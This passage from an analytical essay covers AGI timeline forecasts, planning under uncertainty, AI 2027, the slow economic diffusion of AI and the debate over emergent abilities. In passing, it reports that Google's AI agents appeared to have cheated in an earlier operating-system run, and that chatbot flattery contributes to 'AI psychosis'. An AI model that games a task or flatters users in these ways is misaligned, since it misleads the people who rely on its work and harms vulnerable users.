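| Metaculus, easier question | A "weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
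| Metaculus, harder question | A general AI system also shows robotic skills | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI could take over the world, and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
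| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Differences of opinion and definition both contribute to the spread. The paired questions best show how much the definition matters. Changing the definition moves the date by about four years on Metaculus and by 56 years in the AI Impacts survey.

The dates also move as forecasters see new evidence. AI Impacts' median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A ministry that had adopted the 2022 date would have had to bring its plan forward by 12 years after the next survey. Officials who looked at the whole distribution in 2023 would also have seen a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, a figure that the business professor Ethan Mollick cites in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

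Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the whole field.

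### Choosing between two projects

A distribution lets a planner compare projects that finish at different times. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28 per cent chance that AGI arrives during the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after that, and 24 per cent for all later terms combined.

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two projects, and that each counts only if it finishes before AGI arrives. The values here are invented. The short project is worth 1 and finishes by January 2029, so its expected value is

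1 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.72

The long project is worth 3 and finishes by January 2033, so its expected value is

3 × (1 − 0.28 − 0.35) = 1.11

The long project will probably finish too late, but it is still the better choice. A planner who treated the median of 2030 as a deadline would drop it and give up about a third of the expected value. On these figures, a project has to be worth about twice as much as the short one to justify waiting until January 2033, and three times as much to justify waiting until January 2037.

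Unfinished projects usually still have some value. A half-finished training programme, for example, still leaves some people trained, and some work may be most useful after AGI arrives. Ord also thinks that AI safety and governance probably get less attention now than they will in future, which favours working on them directly now. Taking this into account, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time.

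Ord gives his own books as an example. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so a new book keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. He was unsure whether to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. People working on those risks now tell him that it inspired them. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both of these long projects succeeded, and Ord doesn't say how many comparable ones failed.

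Most institutions can divide their effort among several projects. Ord recommends that governments hedge by spending somewhat more on preparing for AGI arriving early than the probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient credible date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk make the opposite mistake, betting on an early date and neglecting work that takes longer.

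Some plans also depend on conditions that change over time. For instance, American controls on chip exports may keep China behind if transformative AI arrives in 2028. But Ord argues that by 2035 the same controls could have given China 13 years of incentive to build a strong chip industry of its own. He says White House officials considered this risk when they drafted the controls, but were focused on shorter timelines.

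### AI 2027 and the cost of naming a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes vastly more capable than people, all within 2027. About a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it.

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the group began its first draft in January 2024, while his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2038. By publication their medians were 2028 and 2031 respectively, so neither man thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as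 its level of detail allowed.

Many reporters overlooked the forecast's stated uncertainty. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it had never been confident of 2027 and that several articles had compared its old mode with its new median. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, the mode is about two years before the median, so that comparison would show a delay of about two years even if the forecast had not changed.

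Kokotajlo had moved his date, though, from 2028 at publication to December 2030, so the newspapers were right about the direction. AI Futures Project conceded that it hadn't reported the relevant figures prominently. A few months later, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it moved its forecasts for automated coding earlier again.

Ord expects some people to treat the whole subject as discredited when 2027 passes without a transformation. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) already looks forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, and lists predictions to justify it. Kokotajlo seems to have suffered little so far. According to the AI Futures Project, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, eight months after the unflattering headlines, though that was before 2027 had begun.

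Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, may face a similar problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that the company's forecast will have proved clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It also describes Anthropic's confidence in the forecast as unclear, though some of the company's statements suggested a probability above 50 per cent.

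A prediction can be hard to judge even after its date has passed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false" and notes that jagged capabilities make it difficult to evaluate.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* was detailed enough for Kokotajlo and Lifland to check it before 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

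The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Across all the individual predictions, the mean rate of progress was 75 per cent of the predicted pace and the median was 84 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. That choice is reasonable, but they were assessing their own forecast when they made it.

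They used this pace to recalculate the takeoff dates. The scenario's takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

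Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because they also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some of the computing power predictions. They found more misses in the scenario's account of mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

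The August update also clarified that the group's forecast dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. A planner who expects such intervention has to add the resulting delay to those dates.

An inaccurate benchmark forecast may be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters in a separate survey expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overshooting gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks will improve slowly, while others expect fast improvement but doubt that it brings AGI much closer.

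### Why planners still need dates

Some actions take so long that planners have to start them before the evidence is available. If the labour ministry needs new colleges that take five years to build, for example, it has to rely on a forecast.

The median is often the wrong part of the forecast to use. If being late would do great harm, the officials might accept only a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives before they are ready. On Kokotajlo's figures they would have to be ready by 2027, and on Ord's by about 2029. Neither date leaves time to build a college, so they would have to find something quicker or accept a greater risk.

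Planners who wait for a clearer forecast may not get one. The AI Futures Project expects its uncertainty to shrink as evidence comes in, but notes that the uncertainty could grow if AGI starts to look further away, because the probability would then be spread over more years.

Dates can also help people coordinate. Mollick found that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, worked partly as a shared goal. Many companies expected the next generation of chips on schedule and prepared for it, which helped it arrive on time. A widely shared date for AGI might similarly encourage AI companies to meet it, which a government that wanted more time would not welcome. A date can serve as a target for delay too. Axios reported that Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed in July 2026 to slow development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would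 not arrive until 2040.

A named year creates urgency, as the attention to *AI 2027* showed. But in 2024 Mollick found that few organisations accounted for continued AI improvement, even though many planned a decade ahead. He thought talk of superintelligence was partly to blame, because people who must choose between planning for a "machine god" and not planning at all will not plan. He advised organisations to prepare for several futures, from a plateau in capabilities to AGI.

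To give a date, forecasters also have to state their assumptions. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple model of when AI will automate coding. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. This gives a date around May 2028.

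But nobody is sure what today's uplift is. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR study, as roughly the minimum, while a survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. If his other estimates stay the same, starting from 4 moves the date to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Much of the uncertainty about the date therefore comes from uncertainty about today's uplift, which better measurement could reduce.

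The model leaves things out, and its makers adjust the results by judgement. Brendan Halstead lowered the full model's forecast of the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, because that forecast seemed too confident.

### Do better forecasts change decisions?

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether forecasting still helps. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a campaigner for a pause in AI development argued that the danger had been clear enough for at least two years, and that a good plan shouldn't depend on the latest forecast. The campaigner had seen people give up projects that would have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. These people treated the median forecast date as the end and ignored everything that might happen after it.

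One respondent agreed that people rely too much on the median, but defended the research. He or she argued that most of the people who will make the important decisions don't yet expect very powerful AI within a decade, and that forecasts grounded in evidence have already drawn governments' attention to the possibility. The campaigner answered that dates cause panic and tempt people to quibble with the forecast. The respondent thought that specific dates could also rouse people who vaguely feel that disaster is inevitable, and noted that forecasting models sometimes give later dates than those discussed around AI companies.

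An OpenAI policy researcher had made a longer case on the forum in 2022. The researcher and some colleagues had correctly expected AI to get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this hadn't helped them prepare much. They still had to examine each system's abilities and risks when it appeared. The researcher accepted that AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred years would call for different actions, but argued that over a more plausible range of dates, most of the work would be the same, including better risk assessment, regulation and basic safety research.

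The strongest reply was that the probability of AGI determines how much to spend on measures so expensive that funding them means giving up a great deal else. If a measure helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that can justify spending twice as much. Dates also affect work outside AI. If a technology takes 30 years to have an effect and AGI would make it irrelevant, it loses more than half its value for someone whose median forecast for AGI is 20 years away. The OpenAI researcher conceded that some of these funding decisions were a prominent exception.

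The foundation with two projects could ignore most new forecasts. If the chance of AGI before January 2029 stays at 28 per cent, the long project remains the better choice unless the chance of AGI before January 2033 rises from 63 per cent to above 76 per cent. But if the long project were worth 2 instead of 3, its expected value would be 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the short project, and a rise of just over one percentage point in the 2033 figure would make the short project the better choice.

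## Do AI's economic effects arrive gradually?

In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect decades to pass between a new capability and its full effect on the economy. They therefore think that even if a labour ministry knew when AGI would arrive, it would still know little about when jobs will change. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

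### From invention to reorganised work

Their argument borrows from the study of how earlier innovations spread. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan splits the process into stages and gives each an example and a way of measuring it:

| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the product |
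| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation of work and organisations | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

A laboratory can train a better model in months, but each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Developers have to turn the model into a product reliable enough to use. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although people find the task trivial. Workers then have to learn the product, managers have to change who does what, and lawmakers have to decide what to allow.

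How gradually the effects arrive depends largely on whether firms must reorganise before they benefit from AI. If an AI agent could join a company as a new employee does, reading the same emails and using the same software, the company could skip most of that reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" and expect firms to evaluate and integrate AI one process at a time. People who expect fast economic change often disagree with them more about this than about how quickly organisations learn.

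### The electric factory

Much of the historical evidence comes from the economist Paul David, who tried to explain why computers had done so little for American productivity. Robert Solow, another economist, had remarked in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared computers with electricity, which had also taken a long time to raise productivity.

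Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still made up well under 0.5 per cent of the mechanical horsepower in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and passed 50 per cent only in the 1920s. Factory productivity surged in that decade, about 40 years after Edison's first stations, according to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

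Much of the delay came from the way owners first used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners began by adding electric motors that each drove a group of machines through the same kind of shafts and belts, which added equipment without changing how anyone worked. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor and owners could redesign the whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital.

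Some owners had other reasons to wait. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found large productivity gains from electricity. The study also followed the same textile mills over time, because better-run factories might have electrified first, which would exaggerate the gains. Many manufacturers nevertheless kept older power sources, partly because they lacked finance or the infrastructure hadn't reached them. This part of the delay may be much shorter for AI, since a firm with an internet connection can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon.

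Electrification is good evidence that economic effects can be slow to arrive, but poor evidence that they arrive smoothly. David notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark in its spread, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a new method saves a fraction g of the inputs needed to make something, and that a share D of production has switched to it. Production then needs 1 − gD of the original inputs on average, so productivity is

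P = 1 / (1 − gD)

and its growth rate is

g × (dD/dt) / (1 − gD)

where dD/dt is the speed at which production is switching. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, that speed peaks when half of production has switched. The denominator keeps shrinking as D rises, so productivity growth peaks a little later. For a method that halves the inputs, the peak comes when about 59 per cent of production has switched. Productivity is then growing about seven times as fast as when 5 per cent had switched, so a planner who extrapolated from the early years would be badly caught out. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a similar objection in words: AI's effects may be gradual at first, but it doesn't follow that AI will behave like earlier technologies.

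David himself was careful with the analogy. He calculated that electric motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, and that computers' share of the services provided by business equipment grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. He thought such close matches were more likely than not coincidences. He also warned that a productivity surge from computers was not guaranteed, because it depended on business and policy decisions not yet made.

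### Being first or adopting widely

If most of the benefit comes from diffusion, governments racing to build AGI first may be competing over the wrong thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that industrial revolutions shifted power towards the countries that spread a new general-purpose technology through their economies fastest. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy.

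In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) applies the same test to China. He thinks most assessments of its rise put too much weight on its ability to produce inventions and too little on its ability to spread them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who draw on his work, estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones in AI models, but thought China lagged much further in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. A government that accepted this view would spend more on colleges and on getting small firms to adopt AI, and worry less about a rival's lead of a few months.

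Industrial revolutions are rare, so Ding has few cases to generalise from. They are also better evidence about economic strength built over decades than about a weapon or a cyberattack, which a state can use without first changing its economy. His argument would be much weaker if an early lead in AI let a country pull further ahead by automating AI research.

### What firms report

Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau regularly asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether they use AI in any business function. A firm that uses a chatbot only to draft job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some of the growth in a chart that joins the two series therefore comes from the change in wording.

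On the new question alone, use rose from 18 to 22 per cent of firms in eight months, according to two August 2026 accounts, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. If adoption kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate instead, that would take less than three. Either would be much faster than electrification, but the comparison overstates AI's spread because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses it once a week. The survey results are published within weeks, so they lag only slightly behind adoption, but they don't measure how much work has changed.

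McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, meaning that they had moved beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. This matches the diffusion argument's prediction for the early years, but it is not conclusive because the survey recorded only whether there was an effect, not its size. AI's effect on earnings could have grown sharply at the firms that already reported one without changing the 37 per cent.

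Executives may not be good judges of the effect either. Best Practice AI (2026) summarises a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on a survey of 750 corporate executives, who perceived larger productivity gains than were measured, possibly because revenue takes time to catch up. The executives expected little change in total employment in the near term, but those at larger firms expected to cut jobs and those at smaller firms expected to add them. They also expected work to shift away from routine clerical tasks. A labour ministry that tracked only total employment would miss the clerks who have to move to other work.

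Software development shows most clearly where the gains disappear, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). On those figures, each release now takes roughly twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra coding may have improved the software without adding releases, but if so, the improvements did not attract many more users. A ministry that judged AI's economic effect by coding activity would overestimate it several times over.

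### Revenue and users

AI companies' sales are the best evidence of rapid change. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, which scales current sales to a full year, was $9 billion at the start of 2026, $19 billion at the end of February and $30 billion soon afterwards, according to the newsletter issue *AI 163 Mythos Quest*. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue on this measure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from about $20 billion in 2025, though OpenAI had not confirmed the figure.

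Anthropic's revenue doubled about every eight weeks in early 2026 and then roughly every three and a half months up to July, faster than anything grew in the history of electrification. But if both reported figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals about an eighth of one per cent of world output. That share can grow very quickly for a while without affecting most workplaces.

Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. It rose 300-fold between 2023 and the spring of 2026, and two more periods like that would take it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times the world's present output. Growth must slow before then, but the revenue curve doesn't show whether that will happen next year or only after AI has taken over much of the economy's work.

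Revenue is a timely measure and good evidence that companies want AI. But it measures what customers pay for AI, not what they gain from it, so a firm that gets nothing from an expensive system adds as much revenue as one that pays the same and doubles its output. Willison describes a similar measure, the Ramp AI Index, which estimates adoption from the bills of 70,000 companies that use Ramp's credit cards. It shows how fast existing customers can switch models. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and it made up 3.5 per cent of these companies' spending on Anthropic models that month. If spending was even across July, that was about 14 per cent of their Anthropic spending over the last eight days. These firms had already done the slow work of connecting AI to their systems, so they could start using a new model almost at once.

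ChatGPT has spread faster still. Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using it every week. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such numbers by arguing that many people may use a product without using it much. In *AI as Normal Technology* they cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but the responses implied that AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Both figures are now two years old and have probably risen, but the distinction still matters because a ministry deciding how many clerks to retrain needs to know how many hours of work AI assists with.

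### The youngest workers

Job losses would be more direct evidence of change, and economists disagree about whether they have begun. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from the payroll company ADP to follow workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations, employment had fallen 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. In the August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the gap was 19 per cent.

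Other economists found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent on either. Yale's Budget Lab found in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) that the mix of American occupations had been changing only slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the change began before ChatGPT came out. The young programmers in the Stanford study might have struggled even without AI, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back their hiring, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to allow for shocks that hit whole firms.

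The studies may conflict less than they seem to. If young people in exposed occupations made up, say, 2 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by less than 0.4 per cent, which an economy-wide study could easily miss. Records of existing workers' pay also reveal little about graduates whom nobody hired. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds signs that the effects on jobs fall disproportionately on the youngest exposed workers, but describes the evidence on productivity across the economy as early and mixed.

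A gap of this size gives the ministry a reason to look at entry-level hiring now, whatever the cause turns out to be, but not yet to retrain every office worker.

### The trouble with waiting for evidence

Plans based on observed effects can lag far behind those effects. Entry-level hiring may weaken for a year before a study detects it, and economists may argue about the cause for another year. The dispute over young workers has lasted more than a year. Officials who decided in 2025 to wait until the experts agreed would still be waiting, and the measured gap has widened since then.

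They also have to choose which measure to use, and that choice can determine whether the threshold is met. Suppose the ministry had promised extra money once a fifth of firms used AI. Under the Census Bureau's new survey question, it would have had to pay during 2026. The old question was narrower and would have given a lower figure, so a sensible rewording of the survey could have triggered the payment without any firm changing what it did.

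Even a rule based on a well-chosen measure, such as clerical unemployment, may leave out the people it is meant to protect. Official statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed clerk. If firms mostly use AI to avoid hiring beginners, clerical unemployment could stay low even as clerical jobs for beginners disappear. The ministry would do better to track vacancies and new hires as well.

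Measures of output also miss some of the benefits of new technology. David found that firms often use a new technology first to offer better services, such as round-the-clock telephone reservations, which benefit customers but aren't properly counted in output. The benefits of AI may therefore be larger than productivity figures show.

Some of AI's harms do not arise through markets. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to AI companions and to chatbots whose flattery sometimes contributes to what people call "AI psychosis". These effects surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. The harm to users would not have shown up in a productivity index. If anything, a lonely user who spends more hours with a chatbot adds to a company's revenue. Health services and schools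 are more likely than an economics ministry to notice such harm, if they are asked to record it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the evidence of 2026

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of jobs but not of risk. Thompson noted that American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI can acquire dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. He thought this justified extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

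In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow diffusion offers no protection against deliberate misuse. They say their prediction about jobs depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI, whereas the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy an auditor. Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose relying on restrictions on AI companies, because competitors can match the leading models within months, and would rather focus on making society harder to attack. They are more open to testing models before release if it gives defenders time to prepare.

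Narayanan and Kapoor have been sceptical of AI companies' demonstrations. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that the agents appeared to have cheated in an earlier run, and that Google had not released the code for others to check. Student versions of operating systems are also easy to find online. The five still accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to test this ability with long, realistic tasks, because ordinary benchmarks can't measure it.

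The later results from McKinsey and from Demirer and colleagues mostly fit the view of the economy in these replies. The growth in revenue fits it less well, because companies don't usually multiply their spending on something for long unless they expect it to pay.

It is harder to say what evidence would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. Thompson lists things they regard as normal for a new technology, including investment bubbles, powerful monopolies, some job losses and an early period of chaos over safety. Their theory already allows for all of these, so none could count as evidence against it. But they have also committed themselves to a timescale of decades, which would be very hard to reconcile with a surge in productivity across most industries by 2030.

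## Can steady technical progress cause a sudden economic change?

Slow adoption can delay AI's effects on the economy, but those effects may still be sudden when they come. Whether they are gradual depends partly on whether AI itself improves steadily. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the skill of chess programs. For each new record, researchers at AI Impacts extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record had added at once.

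Ten events clearly added more than a century of progress, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Another five added between 10 and 100 years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the trend, but Grace did not count them as clear cases because the earlier data were too patchy or erratic. On average, a trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a clear jump of a century or more in any year, or about 1 per cent per decade.

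About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one jump of the largest kind. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked separately at 50 technologies, estimated a rate of about 4 in 50, and suggested that even this might be too high. Neither of the two AI trends that Grace describes, in chess and image recognition, had a large jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out.

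Some of the jumps came from steady progress. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest liners of the time, but early planes could travel only hundreds of feet. For 16 years planes became faster and flew further without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 their range reached the 1,600 miles or so needed, and the record jumped to about four times a liner's speed. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, cutting the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks anyone following the speeds of rockets and planes could plausibly have predicted this jump.

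AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews reasons why AGI might be an exception to the low base rate of discontinuous progress. The group found none of them convincing, though it considers the question open.

### The recent pace of AI

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single scale of AI capability built from nearly 40 benchmarks. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

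Progress has sped up. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best ordinary models had gained about 6 points a year, but since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024, before those models came out, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation.

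OpenAI's o1 was not a jump by AI Impacts' standard, because its score in December 2024 was about 8 points above the trend for ordinary models, or less than a year and a half of progress at their rate. But extending that trend to June 2026 would have given a best score of about 144, when the actual best was 162. Planners may therefore need to worry more about a change in the growth rate than about a jump. The two often occur together. Grace found 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

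Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of METR's task horizon because the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The same models can therefore form a straight line on the logarithmic scale and a steepening curve in hours of work. Neither measure directly shows how capable AI must be before a firm can do without a bookkeeper.

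### The dispute over emergent abilities

An average of nearly 40 benchmarks could hide jumps in particular skills. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported what they thought were many such jumps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On three-digit addition, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Such abilities worried people concerned with safety, because people could not predict them from tests on small models.

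Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring caused most of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises steadily from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 8, 17, 33 and 59 per cent. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers will make the model seem to learn addition late and quickly.

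Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how far each was from the correct one, and found smooth improvement. In a large collection of published tests, they also found that more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model rated the correct multiple-choice option above all the others.

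Wei answered that a nearly correct sum is still wrong. He has a point about usefulness, since a client won't pay for accounts with four digits right out of five. Partial credit is more helpful for forecasting because it shows progress before the model can do anything useful.

Later work left open the possibility that some thresholds are real. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores were hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered, as well as to the right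 one.

### Long tasks and small errors

Many jobs are like the five-digit sum in that any mistake ruins the result. If an AI gets each of a task's n steps right with probability p, its chance of success is pⁿ. At 99 per cent reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, and raising reliability to 99.9 per cent increases that to 90 per cent.

Suppose that AI's error rate halves every year, starting at 8 per cent per step:

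| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 78% |

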